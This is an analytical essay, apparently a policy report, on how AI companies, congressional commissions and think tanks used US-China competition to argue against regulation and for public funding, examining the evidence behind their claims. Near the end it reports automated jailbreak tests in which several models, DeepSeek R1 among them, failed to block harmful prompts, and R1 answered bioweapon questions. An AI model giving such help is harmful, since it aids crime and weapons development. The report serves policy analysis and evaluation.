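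A week later Politico reported that all twelve signatories had ties to large technology companies or to organisations that took money from them. Several, including Panetta, held positions at Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy that reportedly had Google as a client. Frances Townsend, who had advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, was an adviser to the American Edge Project. The ties do not prove that anyone paid for the letter, and former senior officials often have corporate positions. But House leaders were asked to treat the signatories as disinterested experts, and they needed to know about those positions to decide how much weight to give the letter.

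### Why the bills failed

None of the four bills became law, but the record shows that the China argument played only a limited part in their defeat.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act came closest to becoming law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its version by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022. By then the sponsors had dealt with some of the security objections by extending the bill to platforms with a billion users worldwide, which would bring in TikTok, and by excluding businesses under the Chinese government's control from its protections. These amendments are the clearest effect of the China argument on the bill's text, and they did not weaken the rules for American companies.

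Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, still never called a vote on the bill, and its sponsors probably lacked the 60 votes they needed. Several Democrats feared that it would stop platforms from removing hate speech and misinformation, and California's two senators were uneasy about a law aimed at companies in their state. Many Republicans disliked giving the FTC more power. Technology companies and their trade associations also spent heavily on advertising, often telling consumers that the bill would ruin Amazon Prime and Google's free services. The China argument may have given some senators a respectable reason to oppose a bill they already disliked, but there is no good evidence that it changed the outcome.

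One part of the antitrust package did pass. In December 2022 Congress raised the fees companies pay when they notify regulators of large mergers, and required those companies to disclose subsidies from China and other adversaries. In that law, worry about China strengthened antitrust enforcement.

The main privacy bill of 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, followed a similar course. It would have limited the personal data that companies could collect, and a House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July. In September an official of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that it could make American companies less competitive when the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". The bill never reached the House floor. Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, objected that it would override California's stronger privacy law, and Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate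 committee, thought its enforcement too weak. Both wanted stricter protection, the opposite of what the Chamber wanted.

### China's action against its own platforms

The argument against the bills assumed that China left its technology companies free to grow. That was roughly true when Zuckerberg first testified. China already had a cybersecurity law, but its regulators had mostly tolerated aggressive conduct by the large platforms.

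The claim that China left its own technology companies alone was no longer true by the time of the officials' letter. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma had criticised them in public. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its site. They blocked Tencent's planned merger of two video game streaming companies, made Tencent give up exclusive music rights, and fined the food delivery company Meituan. After the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, regulators removed its app from Chinese app stores and later fined it about $1.2 billion over its handling of data.

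In August 2021 China also adopted the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect that November. A company that relies on consent to use face scans or other sensitive data must obtain that consent separately from any other, a requirement close to the "special consent" that Zuckerberg had endorsed in 2018. Fines can reach five per cent of a company's annual revenue. The United States still had no general privacy law, although the FTC had fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy violations in 2019.

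As Sandberg predicted, Beijing did not break up Alibaba or Tencent. But the broader claim that Chinese platforms were growing without interference was out of date. The twelve officials wrote five months after China fined Alibaba and less than a month after it adopted the privacy law, so they had less excuse for relying on that claim than Zuckerberg had in 2018.

Defenders of the firms can reply, with a lot of truth, that Chinese regulation serves the state and does little to restrain it. The privacy law applies to government bodies but lets them use people's data without telling them if doing so would interfere with official duties. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Some analysts cited by the AI Now Institute see the antitrust campaign as a way to make private companies follow the government's industrial plans. Beijing could also relax the pressure when it chose,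 as it began to do when the economy slowed in 2022.

State surveillance may have helped some Chinese companies. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese face recognition firms whose police contracts gave them more data later produced more commercial software. This finding is probably the best support for Zuckerberg's warning. But the advantage came from police data, and weaker consent rules for Facebook would not have given American companies anything comparable.

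If Chinese regulators had bad motives, that is a good reason not to copy Chinese law or trust it to protect people from their government, but it does not support the claim that regulation would put American platforms at an unfair disadvantage. Fines and blocked mergers cost companies money whatever the regulator's motives, and Chinese companies were facing both while American lobbyists warned that only American companies would.

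### From talking point to institution

The AI Now Institute concluded in April 2023 that the race with China had gone from a "sporadic talking point" to "an increasingly institutionalized position". It supported this with examples and a timeline, but did not measure how often lobbyists used China compared with other arguments. The institute favours stronger antitrust enforcement, so it has an interest in making the China argument look cynical.

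The argument became better organised between 2018 and 2021. In 2018 it was a line in one executive's notes. By 2021 a trade association had developed it into a detailed paper, former officials were publicly endorsing it, and an advocacy group with millions of dollars was promoting it. But the government had not accepted it as policy. President Biden rejected it directly in his July 2021 order on competition, writing that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

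The institute also noticed the argument starting to move into AI regulation. It gave the example of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded group chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI in 2022. Schmidt had earlier led a government commission on AI and national security, which used competition with China mainly to ask for public money.

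## How commissions, think tanks and defence contractors made the case for public money

Technology platforms cited China mainly to argue against new laws, while other advocates cited it to ask for public spending on research, chip factories and military software. These advocates made much of their case through commissions that Congress sets up to study a question and recommend action. A senator or witness can cite a commission's finding as settled, even if it was disputed when the commissioners adopted it.

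### How a judgement becomes a finding

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence law, and the commission closed in 2021 after publishing its final report. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is permanent and dates from October 2000.

Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce picked the commissioners of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), according to The Washington Times (2021). The Democratic and Republican leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three of the twelve members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). This balances the parties but does not guarantee disagreement about China, on which the two parties have held similar views for years.

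Congress also decides what these commissions study. The mandate printed in NSCAI's *The Final Report* required commissioners to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security. They could argue about how much to spend and on what, but a finding that the military was adopting AI too fast would have been an odd response to that mandate. According to its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the USCC must report every year on the national security implications of economic relations with China. This requirement gives its staff more reason to look for threats than for reassurance.

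Neither commission has to prove its conclusions as a prosecutor would. The NSCAI says its members and staff held hundreds of discussions with academics, officials, ethicists and entrepreneurs. They settled their recommendations by consensus, and opened their meetings to the public only after a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the law required it. The USCC is more open. It held six public hearings with 50 expert witnesses for its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) and posted the transcripts. Its staff support their descriptions of China with hundreds of endnotes, but the recommendations have none, and nothing obliges commissioners to recommend only what the evidence in the chapter supports.

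Commissions also save congressional offices work. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an appendix of legislative language and a funding chart for its 66 recommendations. Some recommendations were as specific as $5 million for an Army training scheme. The final report came with draft bills and executive orders.

Later documents cite the finding. After the NSCAI closed, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work. SCSP's *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) cites the NSCAI's final report in proposing regular comparisons of American and foreign technology. In February 2025 Lin (2025), speaking for SCSP, testified to the USCC about China's industrial strength. A year later, the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) took its definition of AGI from that commission's 2024 report. None of these citations is improper,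 but a congressional aide who finds the same view in several documents may grow more confident in it without seeing new evidence, because the documents may all reflect the judgement of one small group.

### The National Security Commission on AI

In March 2021 the NSCAI's commissioners wrote that China was "organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest" (quoted in Majlis, 2021, *Final Report presents the NSCAI’s strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era*). They predicted that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted (quoted in Responsible Statecraft).

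These are claims about ambition and capability. China's 2017 plan gave the ambition claim reasonable support, although a government can want a leading industry without seeing it as a contest with one opponent. CRA's *Artificial Intelligence Is Critical to National Security, Defense, U.S. Economy* (2021) reports a third, weaker claim by the commissioners, that even the largest American technology firms could not compete with the resources China provided. (CRA, the Computing Research Association, represents university departments and laboratories that stood to receive some of the money.) According to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), American multinationals in high-tech industries spent $529 billion on research and development in 2021, and Chinese firms spent $154 billion. The Chinese state finances a larger share of its country's research, and Chinese wages are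 lower, but even after adjusting for wages the American firms spent 80 per cent more.

The commissioners wanted at least $8 billion a year for AI research at the Defense Department and $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026, according to Defense One (2021). Civilian funding was to double every year, which implies about $2 billion in 2022. They also wanted $35 billion for chip manufacturing, according to Federal Budget IQ (2021). Congress and the Pentagon granted only part of these requests.

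| Request in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Civilian AI research: $32 billion a year by 2026 | Spending stayed at a few billion dollars a year |
| Defence AI research: at least $8 billion a year | The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024 |
| Chip manufacturing: $35 billion | Congress provided $39 billion in 2022 |

Congress had authorised a chip programme two months before the commission's final report, during a chip shortage that was closing car factories. The commission was supporting a campaign that was already well advanced, so the chip money is weaker evidence of its influence than it seems.

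The interim report lists the fifteen commissioners without their employers. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud computing business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. Others came from universities, NASA and In-Q-Tel, a venture capital fund that invests for the intelligence agencies. CNBC reported that Schmidt invested in dozens of AI companies while he was chairman, but found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. In December 2022 the Pentagon named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers under a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. But they were the obvious candidates, and the Pentagon had been trying to buy cloud services on that scale since before the commission first met.

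It made sense to include some industry members on the commission, because people who build AI systems know things that Congress needs to hear. However, one of the commission's aims in 2020 was to expand industry's role in military AI research, and the members who adopted that aim included executives of four likely suppliers. Readers needed to know where those executives worked to weigh the advice properly.

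The final report has little about how careful Chinese developers are with AI in general, and most of its discussion of safety concerns the reliability of American systems. It comes closest to a recklessness claim in the chapter on autonomous weapons, where the commissioners found little evidence that rivals had procedures as rigorous as the Pentagon's for making such weapons safe and lawful. Lack of evidence is a weak reason to believe that a secretive army has no testing rules. The commissioners also opposed a global ban on these weapons, partly because they expected Russia and China not to keep their promises, which is a non-reciprocity claim. Yet they recommended talks with China about crisis stability, and a joint commitment that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. President Biden and Xi Jinping made a statement to that effect in November 2024.

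### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Three days after Biden and Xi met, the USCC published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch could sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in military procurement, which would require suppliers to fill those orders first. The commissioners did not say how much the programme would cost.

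They also did not define the programme's goal clearly. They described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, and in the same sentence said it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first description but not the second, so Congress could not have known when the programme had succeeded.

The chapter gives detailed evidence that China is investing heavily in AI, but this evidence does not show that China has a programme to build AGI. It describes the 2017 plan, the AI+ initiative to spread AI through industry, at least $150 billion of state investment in semiconductors since 2014, and an official target of increasing national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.

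Much of the evidence on capability was reassuring. The commissioners found that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips, total computing power and cloud services. They thought China was unlikely to catch up on high-end AI chips at scale on its own. These findings do not obviously justify a wartime programme, though a country that is well ahead may still want to move faster.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". But on the day of publication, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that the 793-page report contained only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He also found basic mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and took them as a sign that the authors knew little about AI.

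Lovely argued that the commission had given no evidence that China was racing, but he did not claim that China wasn't racing. The commission's technical mistakes are a smaller part of his case, since someone can confuse the names of products and still be right about a government's plans. The commissioners could have cited interviews in which DeepSeek's founder had already stated his AGI goal, but they did not. Those interviews would have supported only a narrower claim, since one company's goal is not a national programme.

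The idea came from Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, who defended it in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said he had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. Governments sensibly insure against surprises, but this reasoning would justify a crash programme whatever the intelligence agencies reported. It also treats China's progress as uncertain, but Helberg's statement to Reuters presented the race as a fact.

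Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He acknowledged that there were risks to confront, and said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". His reply addressed which government should control AGI, but Axios had asked about the risk that no government could. His colleague Randall Schriver was more concerned about complacency while China surged ahead.

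The key findings and recommendations neither discuss how careful Chinese developers are nor claim that China is reckless. They also include no safety conditions for the American programme. The commission had at least heard about Chinese regulation, because CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony to a hearing that Helberg co-chaired, assessed China's AI governance. One footnote in the chapter uses the 487 algorithms on an official Chinese registry, which is a regulatory tool, to indicate how many AI systems China has.

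Some prominent advocates of competition with China rejected the proposal. In March 2025 Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, argued in a paper with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke China to retaliate or sabotage it. Congress did not create the programme in the year after the report. President Trump compared his Genesis Mission of November 2025 to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research in the national laboratories.

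### What the think tanks say China wants

Commissions rely on think tanks for witnesses and research, and the think tanks differ over what China is trying to do.

SCSP, which Schmidt funds, describes a broad contest for technological leadership, but its *Key Findings* put the United States ahead in AI, while giving China "daunting leads" in advanced batteries and 5G networks. SCSP's urgency comes partly from its forecast about AGI, which *Artificial Intelligence* warned could arrive as soon as 2025 to 2027. Schmidt has had a direct stake in military technology since 2023, when he founded a company that makes attack drones.

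Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) promises "data-driven analysis" in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It has translated many Chinese documents, and its researchers often find that Chinese claims are exaggerated. The USCC's own chapter cites CSET's findings that most of China's state investment funds fall short of their ambitions and that Huawei's 910B chip improved on its predecessor by less than the company advertised.

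RAND gets most of its income from the US government, much of it from the armed services. Like CSET, it has also received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Transformer traces one influential strategy to a draft by RAND. Under this strategy, democracies would build powerful AI quickly, deny advanced chips to authoritarian rivals, and later offer them a share of the benefits in return for political change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credited the draft when he promoted this "entente strategy" in 2024. The strategy does not depend on China being careless, since someone who thought Chinese laboratories perfectly competent could still support it out of fear of what the Communist Party would do with their systems.

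The Carnegie Endowment, which is funded by its own endowment and by grants from foundations, governments and companies, describes a more practical China. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie fellow, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly argues that Chinese developers are racing "along other axes of progress" than the pursuit of AGI.

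These differences do not follow the funding neatly. Open Philanthropy, whose concern was global catastrophe, funded both CSET and RAND. Transformer names them among the groups that helped persuade the Biden administration that AGI might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. If AGI would do so, denying chips to China makes sense even to someone who is unsure what China intends. In this case a sincere fear of AI strengthened the argument for a race, when it might have been expected to support a joint slowdown by the superpowers.

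The institutions are also not fully independent of each other. Jason Matheny founded CSET, served on the NSCAI, worked in Biden's White House and became head of RAND in 2022. According to Transformer, WIRED traced much of the work behind the October 2022 export controls to Matheny and others with links to CSET. People with the same expertise often move between the same few jobs, and Matheny may well have been right about chips. But agreement between the NSCAI, CSET and RAND is weaker evidence than agreement between three groups that had never shared staff or money would be.

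### The companies with something to sell

Scale AI prepares the data that developers use to train AI models, and it has sold its services to the Pentagon for years. In July 2023 its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that integrated AI into warfare most effectively would win. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". A code at the bottom linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

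Wang's claim was unclear about which kind of spending it compared. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI during 2022 at $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, roughly the reverse of the ratio Wang gave. He may have meant military spending on AI as a share of each country's defence budget, which outsiders cannot measure well. In 2021, CSET researchers estimated from Chinese military purchasing records that the armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, similar in scale to the Pentagon's AI spending.

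Palantir makes software that armies use to combine and analyse intelligence. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Helberg advised Karp while serving as a USCC commissioner, and Reuters mentioned his Palantir job when it quoted him on AGI. He also co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, an annual meeting of technology executives and members of Congress. The AI Now Institute says the forum began in 2023 to combat Chinese influence on the American technology industry. Helberg later became an under secretary of state.

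OpenAI used the argument first, if the New Yorker's account of Sam Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials is correct. The company was then a small nonprofit laboratory that needed far more computing power than its donors were paying for. No public evidence has since confirmed that the Chinese AGI project he described existed. The government did not provide the billions he wanted, and OpenAI turned to private investors, including Microsoft, which has put in $13 billion.

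Setting the claims beside the contracts shows how little can be read from the order of events.

| Company | Claim about China | Pentagon contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Testimony, July 2023; advertisement, January 2025 | Up to $249 million, January 2022 |
| Palantir | Karp's statements over several years | Up to $10 billion over ten years, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Pitch to officials, 2017 | Up to $200 million, June 2025 |

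Scale's largest contract of the period came eighteen months before Wang's testimony, so the testimony cannot have won it. The contract may instead have helped Scale get invited to testify, since congressional committees invite companies that already work for the Pentagon. In March 2025, six weeks after the advertisement, the Pentagon chose Scale for a project to use AI in military planning. The timing here looks more suspicious, but officials normally spend months selecting a supplier, and Scale was already an established one.

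The figures in such contracts usually cap what the government may order. Palantir's $10 billion agreement with the Army also combined 75 existing contracts, many of which predated the current alarm about Chinese AI. Palantir first entered this market by suing the Army in 2016 for the right to compete.

Pentagon budgets raise the same problem on a larger scale. According to Transformer, the department's request for AI more than doubled from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Warnings about China grew louder in those years, but AI also became much more useful, the war in Ukraine showed what drones could do, and officials had an incentive to label existing programmes as AI. The 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, but that figure is not comparable with the earlier totals because it covers drones and unmanned ships as well as software.

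Showing that a claim about China won money requires evidence that officials would otherwise have decided differently. That evidence could come from internal memos explaining a decision, from comparing companies that sold similar products but did not all talk about China, or from comparing programmes the NSCAI recommended with similar ones it left out. Without it, the warnings and the spending may both have had a third cause, such as the rapid progress of AI or a real change in Chinese military power. It would also be hasty to conclude that the warnings had no effect, because sellers presumably do not pay for full-page advertisements they expect to be useless.

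### What the commissions got right

Defenders of the commissions can say that the commissions foresaw China's technical rise. In 2021, when many Americans still regarded Chinese AI companies as imitators, Schmidt was telling reporters that China was catching up. DeepSeek released its R1 model two months after the USCC's report, and it surprised Washington much as Kuiken had told his colleagues to expect. By November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had found Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in wide use across the American economy. The committee attributed this to the models being cheap, easy to adapt and close to the best available in performance. It found no American open-weight model that matched them on price and performance.

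The committee also recalled the House Intelligence Committee's 2012 warning that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE was a threat to American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Waiting for conclusive proof meant that Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it.

The record is more mixed in the details. The House committee believes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the USCC reported in 2026 that the gap in computing power was still significant, mainly because of export restrictions, and that Chinese chipmakers still lagged behind Nvidia. This fits the commission's 2024 judgement that China would struggle to produce high-end chips at scale. The NSCAI's forecast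 is harder to assess because it assumed that the United States would not act, and the United States did act, partly by adopting the tighter controls on chip-making equipment that the NSCAI had recommended.

The commissions deserve credit for taking Chinese engineers seriously when others did not. But their successful forecasts were about capability, and were based on evidence about money, chips and models. Apart from the NSCAI's remarks on weapons testing, the NSCAI and the USCC hardly examined whether China would be careless with AGI, so citing them gives that claim little support.

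## What AI companies told the government in the 2025 Action Plan consultation

Industry executives sat on the commission that asked for public money in 2021. In early 2025 the Trump administration asked AI companies directly what they wanted, and several published their answers.

On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to write an action plan for AI within 180 days. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was one of the three officials in charge, according to CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action*. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Science Foundation asked the public what the plan should contain, with a deadline of 15 March. Officials removed duplicate and irrelevant submissions, leaving 10,068 replies on the official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*.

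The officials had largely decided the plan's purpose when they asked for ways to sustain America's "AI dominance" and to stop "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Before the deadline, Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reported that they had made beating China a major priority. A company that wanted a permit, a contract or an exemption therefore had good reason to present it as a way of beating China. The submissions are better evidence of what companies expected to persuade the administration than of what they believed.

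### Six companies' claims and requests

Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on 6 March. OpenAI (2025) and Google, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), followed a week later. Meta gave its submission to the technology newsletter Platformer, which quoted from it in *America crafts an AI action plan*. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* describes Microsoft's requests. Lima-Strong's survey, *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025), includes those of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

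Several companies asked the government to treat AI training as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission.

| Company | Claims about China | Evidence cited | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability: the US lead is narrowing. Ambition: the Party is set on leading by 2030. Non-reciprocity: China will not respect copyright. Recklessness: hinted at | DeepSeek's R1 model and a security test of it | Preemption, fair use, help with data centres, faster government purchasing |
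| Anthropic | Capability: China is advancing towards powerful AI with military uses. Recklessness: hinted at | Its own tests of R1 | Government testing of models, tighter chip controls, more electricity, more government use of AI |
| Google | Capability: Chinese companies hold a growing number of US patents | Patent counts | Preemption, fair use, looser export rules, more electricity |
| Meta | Capability: Chinese companies could set the world's AI standard | DeepSeek's success | No export controls on open models, fair use, relief from state rules |
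| Microsoft | None in PYMNTS's summary | None in the summary | A better electricity grid, public data for training, worker training |
| Andreessen Horowitz | None in Lima-Strong's summary | None in the summary | Federal leadership on regulation, fair use, support for open models |

Google asked for much the same things as OpenAI but mentioned China only in a passage on patents, where it said that China's US patent grants had risen by more than 30 per cent in a year. That figure covers inventions of every kind. Google also warned of a "global AI competition" without naming the competitor. Uber and JPMorgan Chase, neither of which competes with a Chinese AI laboratory, also wanted federal law to override state AI laws, according to PYMNTS. Both complained about a patchwork of state laws, which is a reason for preemption that does not depend on competition with China.

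Other requests were only loosely related to AI policy. Lima-Strong reported that NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, asked the administration to settle antitrust cases against "major AI investors and innovators", including the one over Google's search engine. In May, after the consultation had closed, Microsoft's *Winning the AI race* (2025) listed a shortage of electricians and pipefitters as an obstacle to winning.

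### OpenAI and the year 2030

Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's fifteen-page letter. It opens by describing an American AI industry that is approaching AGI, "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030".

OpenAI's submission refers to China 33 times, or about twice a page, so the reported count of more than 30 is correct. It uses "PRC" 19 times, "CCP" 12 times, "China" three times and "Chinese" twice. That makes 36, but three phrases, such as "CCP-led China", contain two of these terms and are counted once. Anthropic's submission uses "China" or "Chinese" six times in ten pages.

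OpenAI gave no source for the 2030 claim, and none of the letter's five footnotes is about China. Four support figures about American students, parents and users, and in the fifth, OpenAI says that preemption would require an act of Congress. The 2030 date matches China's 2017 plan, but that plan is about AI in general. By putting the date in the same sentence as AGI, OpenAI encouraged readers to imagine a Chinese state project to build AGI by 2030.

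OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without supporting either description. DeepSeek's founder had funded the company through his hedge fund. OpenAI's narrower warning that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over user data is well founded.

OpenAI then listed four strategic advantages that China enjoyed. Two of them really were about China: its government could marshal resources quickly, and it could use the Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure projects to push Chinese AI on other countries. The other two were American state laws on AI and Western copyright rules, both of which OpenAI wanted to change or avoid. Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. (Its author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, and that he co-hosts a podcast at the New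 York Times, which is suing OpenAI.)

OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. It proposed that companies joining a voluntary federal testing scheme be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. It cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of such rules. OpenAI argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is partly true, since California can do little about a Chinese model that anyone can download. But the size of the disadvantage depends on how much the laws would slow American developers, which OpenAI did not estimate. A campaign for a federal ban on state AI laws began in Congress that spring.

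OpenAI's copyright argument was more dramatic. If Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American ones lost fair use, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". This assumes that Chinese developers can use whatever data they like, and that losing fair use would harm American companies enough to lose them the race. OpenAI said there was "little doubt" about the first assumption, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit developers from infringing intellectual property in their training data, though enforcement may well be weak. As for the second, OpenAI already had licensing agreements with the Associated Press, News Corp and other publishers, so it could pay for at least some of the data it would otherwise have claimed under fair use.

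OpenAI's letter also gave a reason to doubt that losing access to books and journalism would be decisive. It said that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, halving a developer's resources would lower its model's intelligence by about 30 per cent of the gain from a tenfold increase, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. The rule is rough, and books and journalism probably matter more than their share of the data suggests. Still, OpenAI needed to show that losing them would do far more damage than the rule implies.

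OpenAI warned that investors' money for data centres would go to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" if the United States did not move fast. It asked for government purchase guarantees, tax credits and loans, and suggested that a "national security waiver" could exempt some projects from environmental review. It had a direct interest because it had announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre venture with partners in January. It gave no evidence that the investors in question were considering Chinese projects. In October OpenAI (2025) made a better case to the same White House office, pointing out that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. Anyone can check those figures, and they support a claim about capability without assuming anything about China's intentions.

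On government adoption, OpenAI wrote that China had "ambitious targets" for using AI in its administration, security services and armed forces. It wanted faster security approvals and purchasing, and public money for custom models trained on classified data. The most persuasive evidence for these requests concerned US procedures rather than China. OpenAI said that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers, with no clear evidence that the extra time protected government data better.

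### The same rivalry, opposite requests

Anthropic also wanted America to "remain dominant over China". It concluded that the government should do more to restrict chips and examine models.

Anthropic asked the administration to control exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China within the existing limits. Buyers in some countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted to lower this threshold because it thought smugglers could exploit it. It also proposed requiring countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips.

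Anthropic wanted the government to be able to quickly test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that did this work. It thought the law should require developers like itself to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the same institute as the entry point to a "purely voluntary" scheme that would also protect companies from state rules.

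The companies disagreed most sharply over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which developers publish when they release an open model. Anthropic recommended export restrictions on "certain model weights". Meta told the White House that controls on open models would take America out of the race and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard.

Meta and Anthropic both started from the premise that China was a serious rival and that America should stay ahead, but each needed a further premise to reach a policy. Meta assumed that free American models win users and influence abroad. Anthropic was more worried about adversaries obtaining models that they could not have built with the chips available to them. Settling that disagreement requires evidence about who uses open models and what they gain from them, which a more alarming account of Chinese ambitions would not provide.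 Platformer pointed out that researchers had used Meta's Llama models to build applications for the Chinese military, a fact Meta left out of its submission.

The companies' commercial interests explain some of these differences, since Meta gave its models away and Anthropic did not. They do not explain why Anthropic did not ask for fair use, even though authors and music publishers had already sued it over copyright. The companies also agreed on much. OpenAI wanted to maintain strict chip controls on China and suggested extending them to more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted faster permits for power lines and more government use of AI.

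Even the companies' accounts of the race suited their requests. Anthropic said that export controls had "effectively constrained" rivals from making significant advances, which supported its case for strengthening them. A week later OpenAI, which wanted obstacles removed at home, described an American lead that was "not wide and is narrowing". The two submissions gave rather different impressions of the race, though they could both be right if the controls slowed China without stopping it from catching up.

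### What the companies said about Chinese safety

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not say that China's government or developers ignore the dangers of advanced AI. None of them discussed Chinese testing rules or safety research, or asked whether China would slow down if America did.

Anthropic came close to a recklessness claim when it reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was obvious. But Anthropic added that R1 did not have capabilities that directly threatened national security, and that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek may have been careless, or it may have judged R1 too weak for refusals to matter. The test does not show which, and Anthropic used it only to argue that the government should be able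 to test models from any country.

OpenAI wrote in its letter that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" gave instructions for crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and called this a reflection of the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property. The letter linked to tests by the networking company Cisco, whose researchers used an automated method to get around models' safeguards. DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of their 50 harmful prompts. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96 per cent of them and OpenAI's own GPT-4o 86 per cent, although OpenAI's o1-preview failed on only 26 per cent. The Party's attitude does not explain Llama's high failure rate, so it may not explain R1's either.

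OpenAI contrasted "democratic AI" with "autocratic, authoritarian AI" and listed technical standards that "keep AI safe for everyone" among the democratic principles, which suggests that AI built under the Communist Party lacks them. That does not follow, because a government can censor chatbots and spy on their users while strictly controlling how companies release dangerous models. OpenAI's warnings about surveillance and political control are well supported, but they concern how the Chinese state would use AI and reveal little about how much risk of an accident it would accept.

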